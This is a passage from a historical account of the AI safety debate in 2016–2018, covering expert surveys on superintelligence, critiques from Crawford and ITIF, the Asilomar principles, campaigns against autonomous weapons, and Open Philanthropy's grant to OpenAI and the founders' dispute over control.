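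Oren Etzioni, who had signed FLI's open letter in 2015, tried to count them. In March 2016 the AAAI sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, whom it honours for sustained contributions to AI, usually over at least ten years. The survey had one question. It quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows replied, or 41 per cent. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the percentages, from which the numbers of fellows follow:

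| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* on 20 September, under a headline denying that experts saw superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. He treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and so counted 74 of the 80 fellows, or 92.5 per cent, as having no reason to worry.

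Russell replied with Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale and a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, they pointed out that one could just as easily say that 75 per cent of the experts thought superintelligence was inevitable. Both figures include the 54 fellows who chose "more than 25 years". Etzioni grouped them with those who said "never", while Dafoe and Russell grouped them with those who expected superintelligence sooner. Russell was one of the 54, and he objected to being counted as someone who saw no threat.

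Etzioni's poll had not asked about threats. Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller had asked about them in an earlier survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers. Dafoe and Russell reported that more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. That survey's question was more relevant than Etzioni's, but only 29 of the 100 researchers had replied, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people.

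Etzioni's question also did not measure how certain the fellows were. A fellow who saw a 10 per cent chance of superintelligence within 25 years and an even chance within 60 would naturally answer "more than 25 years", as would one who expected it in 500 years. A fellow could therefore have shared Karnofsky's estimate of the chance of transformative AI within 20 years and still chosen the answer that Etzioni found reassuring.

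With these misunderstandings cleared up, the disagreement was mostly about how long it would take to make superintelligence safe. Researchers could wait if a few years would be enough, even if most of the 54 were right about the date, but not if the work would take decades. Neither survey included a question about this.

Etzioni was less dismissive than his headline suggested. He told Inverse that it was reasonable to think about malevolent AI on a scale of 50 or 100 years, but that it was not an urgent problem. In a response on 2 November, he apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but maintained that claims about AI risk should depend on data.

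### The survey of machine-learning researchers

In May 2017, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, John Salvatier, Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans published *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, which provided better data. In 2016 they had sent a survey to all 1,634 researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of them (21 per cent) had replied.

Respondents to the survey gave probabilities instead of a single date. Some gave the year by which they saw, for example, a 50 per cent chance of human-level machines, while others gave the probability for a fixed year. The survey used both forms of the question because people can answer them differently. It defined human-level machines as able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. On average, respondents saw a 50 per cent chance of this by 2061, according to an extract from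 Toby Ord's *The Precipice* in Nautilus.

That date depended heavily on the wording. Other respondents were asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and the average date they gave for a 50% chance of this was more than 70 years later. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, the two dates should have been close. The survey is therefore good evidence that researchers were uncertain, but it is not a reliable guide to when human-level AI would arrive.

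Both sides could cite the survey's answers about danger. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 per cent, and respondents overall considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones. The survey also presented Russell's argument that a highly capable machine might pursue the wrong objective. About 70 per cent of those asked thought he had identified a problem of at least moderate importance, but 63 per cent were closer to Ng's view and thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field.

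The people running the survey had a stake in the subject. Dafoe had just argued publicly with Etzioni, and AI Impacts and Evans had both received grants from FLI. Researchers interested in the long-term future of AI may also have been more likely to reply. But the survey reported results that were awkward for the campaign, which makes it more credible than a poll designed to support one side.

### Bias and who sets the agenda

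Kate Crawford, who studied the social effects of data at Microsoft's research laboratory, was more interested in who feared superintelligence than in when it might arrive. *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, her New York Times article of June 2016, called that fear a distraction from the harm AI was already doing. Google's photo application had labelled black people as gorillas. The news organisation ProPublica had found that software used by American courts to predict who would commit another crime wrongly marked black defendants as high-risk about twice as often as white ones.

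A program that learns from records of unfair decisions may repeat the unfairness, even if nobody intends it to. Predictive policing software, for example, can send more officers to a neighbourhood where police made many arrests in the past. The officers then make more arrests there, and the new records appear to confirm the prediction.

Crawford also objected that the loudest voices in the debate about superintelligence were affluent white men, and that perhaps for them the greatest threat was a machine that could dominate them. She argued that the AI systems then in use threatened people who already faced discrimination.

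Her examples are strong reasons to work on bias, but they don't show that the longer-term danger is imaginary. Her argument about the agenda is harder to answer, though it doesn't refute anything Bostrom wrote. People tend to notice the problems that could affect them, donors fund the problems they notice, and FLI's own advisory board was almost entirely male.

Some people on the other side tried to connect the two sets of concerns. Russell argued that even machines much less intelligent than people need the right values. His slides, *Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2017), asked whether all mistakes in labelling photographs are equally serious. A program trained only to make as few mistakes as possible will treat calling a person a gorilla as no worse than confusing two breeds of dog. Its designers have given it the wrong objective, and Russell feared the same mistake with a superintelligent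 machine.

This explains part of Crawford's first example, but it leaves open whose values the machine should learn. At a debate in Washington in June 2015, Russell said it would be hard to specify the right goals because people don't always agree on common values, according to ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015).

Although the Leverhulme Centre covered both present and future problems, Crawford went on to found a separate organisation, the AI Now Institute at New York University, with Meredith Whittaker of Google. It opened in November 2017 and concentrated on AI's present effects. Critics continued to call concern about existential risk a distraction, for example in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie.

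### The Luddite award

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that campaigns for policies to speed up innovation, hosted the Washington debate. Its president, Robert Atkinson, appeared with Russell, Nate Soares of MIRI and the roboticists Manuela Veloso and Ronald Arkin. Their estimates of when superhuman machines might arrive ranged from 5 to 150 years, but they generally agreed that researchers should try to make machines behave as intended. FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?* reports that Soares said he wasn't asking anyone to stop developing AI. Atkinson supported work on safety but accused some of the panel of Luddism. He feared that "doomsday scenarios" would frighten away research funders or lead to a backlash.

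That December, ITIF nominated "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse for its annual Luddite Award, which it described as a prize for the year's worst "innovation killers" (ITIF, 2015). The ten nominees also included campaigners for a ban on "killer robots". The "alarmists" won with 27 per cent of a public vote, ITIF (2016) announced on 19 January. The announcement named Musk and Hawking, though Atkinson said he didn't think either man was personally a Luddite. A year earlier, the main award had gone to American states that stopped Musk's company Tesla from selling cars directly to customers, according to ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards*.

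Atkinson gave his full argument in *"It's Going to Kill Us!" and Other Myths About the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He argued that slowing AI down would harm people, because wages would grow more slowly and medicine would improve later. He therefore recommended an "innovation principle", under which governments would assume that AI will be good on the whole and deal with its risks if they arise. He also wanted governments to fund research into making AI safer. But he listed both "algorithmic bias" and human extinction among the myths, so he disagreed with Crawford as much as with Bostrom.

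The innovation principle, which is to act on risks once they arise, works well for faults that people can notice and repair. Bostrom and Russell were worried about a mistake that nobody could correct afterwards, so acting then would be too late. Atkinson answered that people would never build human-level machines unless they were largely safe, but this assumes that the builders could tell whether the machines were safe.

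Russell and Tegmark had replied to the nomination on Christmas Eve. In *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (2015), they said their goal was to keep AI research going by making sure it remained beneficial. They argued that a serious accident would damage public confidence more than research on preventing one. They added that investment in AI had grown during two years of public argument about its risks, and cited OpenAI's billion dollars, although OpenAI never received most of that money as a non-profit. The general growth in investment is still good evidence that the warnings had not frightened investors away.

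Karnofsky shared the fear of early regulation, which had some basis, since Musk and Altman had both publicly favoured regulating AI. Russell wrote that nobody was then arguing for limits on AI research, but that scientists could control it if necessary, as molecular biologists had done after a meeting at Asilomar in 1975, when they decided against genetically engineering people. ITIF had reason not to be reassured, since his example was a case of scientists restricting research.

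The United States did not introduce early regulation. In October 2016 a White House report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy. Etzioni welcomed the report and said it had partly allayed his concern about how the media presented Bostrom's work.

### The Partnership on AI

On 28 September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that would study good practice in AI, publish its research and explain the technology to the public. They said it would not lobby governments. Its first co-chairs, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, had both helped to organise FLI's conference in Puerto Rico.

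The founders promised outsiders as many board seats as the companies had. Amodei, by then at OpenAI, took one in January 2017, when Apple also joined. In May, FHI, the Leverhulme Centre, Etzioni's Allen Institute, Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online, became members, so the organisation now included people who had disagreed with each other in print about superintelligence.

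The Partnership on AI's programme covered much of what the critics had asked for, including fairness, the effect of AI on jobs, and the safety of systems used in areas such as medicine and transport. It had no separate heading for superintelligence. Russell nevertheless listed the Partnership with FHI, MIRI, FLI and OpenAI as organisations that aimed to turn AI research towards provably beneficial systems, and the *Timeline of AI safety* counts it among the signs that the subject was becoming mainstream in 2016. The companies funded the Partnership and it had no power to make them follow its recommendations, so membership is weaker evidence of a company's commitment than a change in what it builds.

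## 2017: the Asilomar principles and the campaign on autonomous weapons

The critics Andrew Ng, Oren Etzioni, Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker joined people they had criticised at FLI's second conference, held from 5 to 8 January 2017 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. The participants agreed on 23 principles for the development of AI. Later that year Musk and FLI appealed more directly to governments and the public, partly through a campaign against weapons that select their own targets.

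### The Asilomar conference

*Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists nearly 160 attendees, about twice as many as at the Puerto Rico conference. Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who had signed the 2015 open letter without going to that conference, attended this one. So did Larry Page, Sam Altman, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Anthony Romero, head of the American Civil Liberties Union. All three founders of CSER gave talks or sat on panels, according to CSER (2017). Musk, Tallinn and Open Philanthropy were among the sponsors.

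In Puerto Rico people had discussed which research to do. By 2017 some research had been done, and FLI's grantees met for two days before the Asilomar conference to present their work. Scott Alexander, the blogger who had criticised OpenAI's plans, attended as a guest and described the conference in *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), on Slate Star Codex. He heard a lot about Russell's idea of machines that are uncertain about what people want. The technical researchers seemed to think this was possible, but only if they rebuilt reinforcement learning from the ground up. Alexander saw this as a perfect example of Bostrom's argument for starting early.

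As in Puerto Rico, the main session on superintelligence took one afternoon. Alexander thought this was a good tactic, because sceptical researchers could tell their friends they had come to hear about unemployment or biased algorithms. One of the most popular talks was about "breaking the taboo" on AI safety. The speaker mentioned a young researcher who had hidden his interest in the subject from his professor, and later learned that the professor was hiding the same interest from everyone else.

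That afternoon, nine panellists took turns saying whether superintelligence was possible. Everyone said yes until Musk's turn. He said no, and the audience laughed because they knew he believed the opposite (Metz, 2018, *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*). The panel included Bostrom, Russell and Tallinn, so their agreement is weak evidence of opinion in the field. Alexander thought the event as a whole had convinced everyone present that everyone else valued alignment research, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

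### How the participants chose the principles

FLI's staff compiled a long list of opinions on how to manage AI, starting with published reports on its opportunities and dangers. They looked for overlaps, turned the list into draft principles, and asked the participants for suggestions before the conference. At Asilomar, small groups discussed a revised draft, added new principles and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one. FLI then surveyed all the participants about every version. At least 90 per cent of participants supported each of the 23 principles on the final list, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017).

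Alexander called most of the drafts "generic platitudes". He heard that people at some discussion tables rolled their eyes, while people at others nearly came to blows.

A 90 per cent threshold favours wording that people can interpret in different ways. Up to a tenth of the participants could have rejected any one principle, so fewer than 90 per cent may have supported the whole list. If different people objected each time, ten principles would be enough for everyone at the conference to have rejected at least one. FLI's account has no figures for individual principles, so it is impossible to tell how much the objectors overlapped.

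### What the signatories accepted

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) divides the list into three groups:

- **Research issues** (five principles). Researchers should aim for beneficial intelligence, and investment in AI should come with money for work on safety, law, ethics and economics. Developers should cooperate with one another and talk to policymakers.
- **Ethics and values** (13 principles). These cover safety, privacy, human control and a fair share of the benefits. If a system causes harm, people should be able to find out why, and a court that relies on one should be able to get an explanation. Another principle is that an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided.
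- **Longer-term issues** (five principles). These cover the possible limits of AI, planning for advanced AI, catastrophic risks, self-improving systems and superintelligence.

The 2015 open letter did not use the words "risk" or "superintelligence". The Asilomar principles use both, as well as "existential risks", and LeCun, Bengio and Demis Hassabis signed them. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reports that MIRI's staff signed too. Prominent AI researchers were thus willing to endorse language that FLI had left out two years earlier, but the principles did not commit them to much.

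The principle on race avoidance reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had modelled this kind of race in 2013. The principle does not specify the standards or who should set them, and a laboratory can sign it and still work as fast as possible. It also does not help a team decide whether to slow down alone when its rivals refuse to cooperate.

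The "capability caution" principle is that, since there is no consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about upper limits on what AI will be able to do. Signatories didn't have to believe that superintelligence was likely, only that nobody should confidently rule it out. Two of them interpreted the principle very differently. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at Louisville, compared it to cryptography, where designers assume the worst case, and concluded that people should prepare for AI to become as capable as possible. Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed with the wording but was bothered that it seemed to imply superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He was much more worried about job losses and terrorists using AI. His complaint has some basis, since the principle includes no corresponding warning against assuming fast progress.

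The principle on recursive self-improvement is stricter. Systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". The principle doesn't specify the measures or who would check them. Because it applies to systems "designed" to improve themselves, it may not cover a system that learns to do so without anyone intending it, or a company that uses AI to help its engineers build the next version.

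The common good principle restates the one Bostrom proposed in *Superintelligence*, including its appeal to widely shared ethical ideals, and adds that the benefits should not go to just one state or organisation. Read literally, it would bar a company from building superintelligence mainly for its shareholders. But almost any developer can claim to be working for humanity, and the signatories did not name anyone to judge that claim or decide which ideals are widely shared.

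People who think the probability of an existential risk is close to zero can accept even the principle on existential risks, because it requires almost nothing of them. It calls for efforts in proportion to a risk's "expected impact", which depends on how likely the risk is as well as how bad it would be.

### Criticism and defence

FLI's page showed 5,720 signatures in April 2026. An earlier, undated count on the same page listed 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others, so about two-thirds of the signatories at that point came from outside the field.

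One criticism is that nobody can enforce the principles, because there is no penalty for breaking them and most are too vague for anyone to prove a breach. Another is that a small group wrote them, with FLI preparing the drafts and taking the votes at its own conference. Alexander noted that the participants were mostly American and European and lacked similar contacts among AI researchers in China and Russia, whose help they might need to defuse an arms race.

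In its defence, FLI said the conference was meant to discern the AI community's shared vision, "should it exist". The *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) said the organisers hoped the principles would provide "material for vigorous discussion" and "aspirational goals". FLI also published Weld's doubts alongside more favourable comments, which suggests that it did want a discussion. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about enforcement but a weaker one to the complaint about authorship, because the votes show what was agreed by FLI's guests, who may not have represented the field.

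In August 2018 the state of California unanimously endorsed the Asilomar principles. Jessica Cussins of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) said the endorsement would help establish "a framework of shared values" between policymakers and researchers (FLI, *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles*, 2018).

### Autonomous weapons

The campaign on weapons began before the Asilomar conference. On 28 July 2015, at a leading AI conference in Buenos Aires, Russell and Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, announced an open letter calling for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The letter was Russell's idea, according to GBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015), and FLI helped organise it.

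The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) defines these weapons as ones that select and attack targets without human intervention. An armed quadcopter that searches for people matching a description would count, but a cruise missile or a drone whose remote pilot chooses the targets would not. The signatories thought such weapons could be feasible within years. Because autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, don't require expensive, hard-to-obtain materials, the signatories expected them to become cheap, spread everywhere and reach terrorists and dictators through the black market. They acknowledged that replacing soldiers with machines could reduce casualties for the side that owns the machines, but warned that it could also make going to war easier.

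This danger did not depend on superintelligence. Walsh later said he was worried about "stupid AI" that could not tell soldiers from civilians. But a treaty would also matter to people worried about more powerful systems, because it would show that governments could agree to limit a dangerous use of AI. The signatories also feared that AI weapons would cause a public backlash against their field and deprive society of AI's benefits. They pointed out that chemists and biologists had supported bans on chemical and biological weapons.

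*Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015) announced that over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people had signed by the next day. The Future of Life Institute (2015) later counted 2,981 researchers and 17,190 others, and the total had reached 34,378 by May 2026. The letter attracted far more signatures than the Asilomar principles, even though it contained a specific political demand.

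Walsh organised a second letter in August 2017, from the founders of AI and robotics companies. The press release, which FLI published as *Killer robots* (2017), counted 116 founders from 26 countries. They included Musk, Hinton and Bengio, as well as Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, who had ruled out military uses when they sold their company. The founders addressed the letter to the member countries of the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The UN had cancelled a group of government experts' first meeting on autonomous weapons, planned for 21 August, because a few countries had not paid their contributions.

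Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk and AI Experts Call for Total Ban on Robotic Weapons*, noticed that the letter was "more circumspect" than the press release, which called for a ban. The founders did not use the word "ban" in the letter, the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017). They asked governments to prevent an arms race and "find a way to protect us all from these dangers", which a founder who wanted strict rules but no ban could sign. The newspaper headlines therefore overstated what the founders had agreed to, much as they had with FLI's first open letter.

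In November 2017, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of tiny drones hunt down and kill people. The film was shown that month at the UN convention's meeting in Geneva. FLI claims over 100 million views, including copies that other people posted, but that isn't evidence that any government changed its policy. According to FLI, ministers were still calling in September 2026 for negotiations on a binding treaty to begin.

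### Musk's speech and the dispute over publicity

On 15 July 2017 Musk told a meeting of US state governors in Rhode Island that AI was "the greatest risk we face as a civilization" (Fortune, 2017). Governments usually regulate a technology after something has gone wrong, but Musk argued that AI was a rare case in which they had to act beforehand, because "by the time we are reactive in AI regulation, it'll be too late" (SiliconANGLE, 2017).

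Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, called Musk's views "pretty irresponsible" in a live video. He said such warnings could threaten the benefits of self-driving cars and AI in health care. Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited". They had already argued about it in private in November 2014, when Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner with LeCun and others from Facebook, who failed to persuade Musk that he was wrong.

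Subbarao Kambhampati, the head of the AAAI, was a more awkward critic for the campaign. He had sat on a panel at Asilomar six months earlier, and FLI had spent two years trying to win over researchers like him. He wanted an open discussion of AI's effects on society, but said that "Mr. Musk's megaphone" was distorting it by focusing on far-fetched scenarios (Futurism's *AI Researchers Disagree With Elon Musk’s Warnings About Artificial Intelligence*).

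His reaction shows the main reason for working quietly. Only AI researchers could do most of the technical work on safety, and they were less likely to take it up if the public associated it with killer robots from films. Karnofsky had the same worry in 2016 and also feared premature regulation. Nobody yet knew what rules would make advanced AI safe, so early laws might not have reduced the danger. MIRI had left most publicity to other organisations, though mainly because it thought they were better at it.

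Hassabis took a position between Musk's and Zuckerberg's. In 2018 he told Metz that he considered both views extreme, but that researchers should use the time available to prepare. He had signed the founders' letter on weapons, so he was willing to speak out about a specific use of AI that governments could restrict, even though he did not share Musk's more general alarm.

The case for publicity is strongest if the first serious accident might be irreversible. Musk's argument then applies, and companies can ignore quiet persuasion. Quiet persuasion also failed to convince some of the people it reached. Etzioni attended both FLI's conference and its debates, yet in March 2018 he told an audience in Palm Springs that worrying about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists. But Allan Dafoe of FHI told Metz that year that people could now discuss AI's risks without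 seeming lost in science fiction. Musk's warnings and FLI's conferences took place during the same years, so it is hard to say which did more to bring about this change. FLI continued to use both methods, and in 2023 it made its most ambitious public appeal up to then, an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months.

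## 2017: Open Philanthropy joins OpenAI's board and the founders split

While FLI was appealing to governments and the public, Open Philanthropy tried to influence AI development from inside a laboratory. In March 2017 it announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, was to join OpenAI's board. That summer OpenAI's founders concluded that they would need far more money than donors were giving. They agreed to set up a company but could not agree on who would control it, and Musk left in February 2018. He sued OpenAI in 2024, and the case went to trial in 2026.

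### What the $30 million was for

Open Philanthropy would pay OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. The total was more than four times AI Impacts' estimate of what the whole field of AI safety spent in 2016.

Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than from what the money bought. Karnofsky and one other board member would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week. He would argue for alignment research, close analysis of the policy problems that AI might cause, and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy could also put OpenAI in touch with groups such as FHI, which it was funding too.

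OpenAI had asked only about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy answered with the larger proposal because it wanted close ties with an organisation outside universities and governments that was openly trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the technology and employed leading researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. The start-up Vicarious might have fitted it too, but published much less about its work.

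Open Philanthropy thought that leading laboratories that took safety seriously would probably be essential to reducing the risk. If companies overtook universities in AI research, it reasoned, safety researchers would need to work inside those companies. It also expected such a laboratory to make AI safety more respectable, offer careers in it, and help shape policy if transformative AI seemed close.

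The size of the grant depended on an argument about timing. Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to be extraordinarily important, with far more influence than any organisation that worked only on risk. Suppose that the chance of such an early arrival is 10 per cent, Karnofsky's minimum estimate. Suppose also, with invented figures, that there is a 50 per cent chance that OpenAI is then a leading laboratory, and a 20 per cent chance that a board member can change its behaviour for the better:

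0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01

Open Philanthropy would then be paying $30 million for a 1 per cent chance of making the technology's arrival safer. It said it was generally willing to spend a lot on a fairly small chance of a very large effect. It did not try to estimate the last of the three figures, which is the hardest.

The two organisations had once disagreed about openness. When OpenAI launched in 2015, it emphasised distributing AI widely. Open Philanthropy thought this might reduce the risk, but might also increase it if institutions needed to keep some breakthroughs secret to prevent accidents or misuse. OpenAI had since published material closer to Open Philanthropy's view, and by 2017 Open Philanthropy knew of no clear disagreement on the subject. It expected that they might disagree about other things, and thought that debate between organisations with the same values but different starting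 assumptions would be useful.

### The disclosed ties and the case against the grant

Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, who later co-founded Anthropic with her brother.

An outsider could reasonably doubt that Open Philanthropy had judged OpenAI impartially. It had chosen OpenAI and DeepMind as the two leading candidates largely on its technical advisers' opinions, and at least two of those advisers worked at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy disclosed this, so readers could allow for it, but they still had no independent opinion to rely on. It had also consulted other AI laboratories and safety organisations, and it thought the existing friendships would help the two staffs talk to each other. The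 advisers were right about OpenAI's importance. It went on to create ChatGPT, and by 2026 it was valued at $852 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*.

The grant could also have increased the danger. It was for general support, so OpenAI could spend it on making AI more capable, which was most of its work. A stronger competitor to Google could leave everyone less time for safety. Open Philanthropy said, in a different context, that OpenAI had significant other sources of money. If so, the grant probably made only a modest difference to the speed of OpenAI's research. But if OpenAI could replace the money, Open Philanthropy also had little financial power over it, so Karnofsky would have to rely on his board vote and his ability to persuade people.

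For the same sum, Open Philanthropy could have paid for five more centres like Russell's at Berkeley. It expected the amount to surprise readers and gave some reasons for it. It thought nobody could plan well for events more than ten years away, so it preferred being able to respond to many possible futures to backing any single line of research. It also disliked supplying too much of one organisation's budget, which explains why it did not give MIRI or FHI $30 million. This was less of a problem with OpenAI than with the others it funded in this field. It could still have kept the money until more safety projects were ready, as Karnofsky had advised donors to do in 2012.

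Open Philanthropy planned to ask every year whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did. OpenAI's founders were soon discussing a far larger change than any Karnofsky had proposed.

### The cost of competing with Google

Most of what is known about the founders' dispute comes from emails that OpenAI selected and published in December 2024.

On 12 June 2017 Ilya Sutskever told Musk that 95 per cent of progress came from running large experiments quickly. He said that a big cluster of computers had previously only let a laboratory run more experiments at once, so a university group could still compete with Google. Now engineers could combine hundreds of processors in a single experiment, so the smallest cluster a laboratory needed to compete had grown 10 to 100 times. OpenAI was teaching a program to play the video game *Dota 2*, and each experiment already took more than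 1,000 processor cores for a simplified game between two players. The full game, with five players on each side, would need experiments at least ten times as large.

A month later, Sutskever said that OpenAI had 600 graphics processors, the chips used to train neural networks, and needed 5,000 as soon as possible. He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, had about 100,000. The processors OpenAI needed would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. One year's money from Open Philanthropy would cover little more than half of that. OpenAI's spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially, though he believed that people could eventually build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware, a limit more than 300 times the whole grant.

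Sutskever also wrote that robotics should be "completely solved" within three years, which did not happen. He was too optimistic about how soon the technology would work, but right that leading laboratories would need far more computing power.

Musk and the others began to discuss forming a company. On 13 July Brockman talked to him about merging with Cerebras, a start-up that was designing AI chips. Brockman wrote that evening that Musk thought a non-profit had definitely been right early on but might not be right any more. Brockman and Sutskever agreed. Eight days later Musk sent them an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and said it might be another reason to change course. Brockman suggested that OpenAI remain a non-profit until the end of 2017 and become a for-profit business, doing research and making hardware, in 2018. It would then become a government project,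 at a date he marked with question marks.

On 11 August, OpenAI's program beat the world's best players at the two-player version of *Dota 2*. That night, Musk wrote that the win was "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step.

### Who would control the company

The founders negotiated for about six weeks. Shivon Zilis, acting as a go-between, told Brockman on 4 September that Musk sounded fairly immovable about owning 50 to 60 per cent of the shares. According to OpenAI, Musk said on a call that he didn't care about the shares personally but needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. OpenAI also says he insisted on being chief executive. On 15 September Musk's wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, as the new home for OpenAI.

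Musk had explained his plan for its board in an email shortly after midnight on 13 September. He would appoint four directors, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold the other three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly as investors and independent members joined. His share of the votes would fall to a third with 12 directors and to a quarter with 16, the least he was comfortable with. He added that, in his experience, a board of good, smart people almost never had a serious fight that a single vote decided.

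But Musk's share of the seats would fall only if the board grew, and he wanted each new director to need the consent of all but one of the existing directors. His four appointees could therefore have blocked any candidate. The three founders could have done the same, which would have stopped him from packing the board with allies, but they could not have ended his majority without his agreement.

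Sutskever and Brockman came close to accepting, but on 20 September they sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that they wanted to work with Musk so much that they would give up shares and personal control and make it easy for him to fire them. However, they warned that his structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he didn't want this, yet he had also said that he needed to be chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he hated the role.

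Musk had argued that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They replied that once the company was on course to build AGI, it would be much more important than any individual. They also argued that since Musk shared their worry that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create an "AGI dictatorship", it was a bad idea to found a company in which Musk could create one.

They had doubts about Altman too. He had stood up to Musk when they had not, but they did not understand why he wanted so badly to be chief executive, and his stated reasons kept changing. They asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They also criticised themselves, writing that the prospect of making money within two or three years had influenced them and was the reason they had not pressed Musk about control.

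Musk answered nine minutes later that he had had enough. He told the others to either leave and do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a non-profit. He said he would give no more money until they firmly committed to stay, because otherwise he would be a fool paying for them to create a start-up. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure.

Both sides later used this exchange in the lawsuit. Fortune (2025) reported that Musk's side saw it as showing his displeasure at the idea of abandoning the non-profit. OpenAI says that Musk wanted a for-profit company as long as he controlled it, and lost interest when the others refused. The emails support OpenAI's account of the summer, since Musk helped plan the company and his employee registered it. They support Musk more narrowly, since he told the others in writing, once the talks had failed, that he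 would pay only for a non-profit, and Altman's reply encouraged him to think that he would get one.

The argument also damaged relations among the people who stayed. According to notes in the court file, Altman said he had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever and found some of their messages childish. He told them he needed ten days away to figure out how much he wanted to work with them.

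Karnofsky, who was supposed to help oversee OpenAI's governance, is not a named participant in the September emails. The only evidence of his opinion is third-hand. Best of AI, a website that summarises news articles, reports that Altman described Karnofsky as "irked" by the move towards a for-profit and said Karnofsky might have offered more money if OpenAI stayed as it was. Even if that is accurate, there is no evidence that he affected the outcome.

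### Tesla and Musk's departure

OpenAI says that Musk next proposed making it part of Tesla, his car company, with an immediate budget of $1 billion that would grow exponentially. OpenAI's staff did not want to work at Tesla. Brockman and Sutskever had already objected to buying Cerebras through Tesla, because a company obliged to make money for its shareholders might not put OpenAI's mission first.

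On 31 January 2018 Musk wrote in an email that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He ruled out raising money by selling a new cryptocurrency (an initial coin offering) because he thought it would destroy OpenAI's credibility. He saw two possible paths, a major expansion of OpenAI and a major expansion of Tesla's AI work, and suggested that both might happen at once. He also called OpenAI's board "very weak". OpenAI's timeline overstates the email by summarising it as a claim that OpenAI would certainly fail unless it merged into Tesla.

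Brockman replied that evening that the best future would come from expanding OpenAI. He wanted it to grow from about 100 employees at the end of 2018 to 900 two years later, while trying to remain a non-profit, because he saw "the moral high ground" as its greatest asset. OpenAI also had to put more effort into safety, he wrote, because it didn't matter who won if everyone died. He added that there were potential donors but that investors were much keener. Growing this much while remaining a non-profit was hard, and OpenAI later chose to take money from investors.

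Musk said goodbye to the staff at a meeting on 20 February and resigned as co-chair. According to OpenAI, he encouraged them to try to raise billions of dollars a year and said he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla, the only company he thought could find that much money. In December he told the founders that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that, without a dramatic change, he put their chance of mattering next to Google at 0 per cent.

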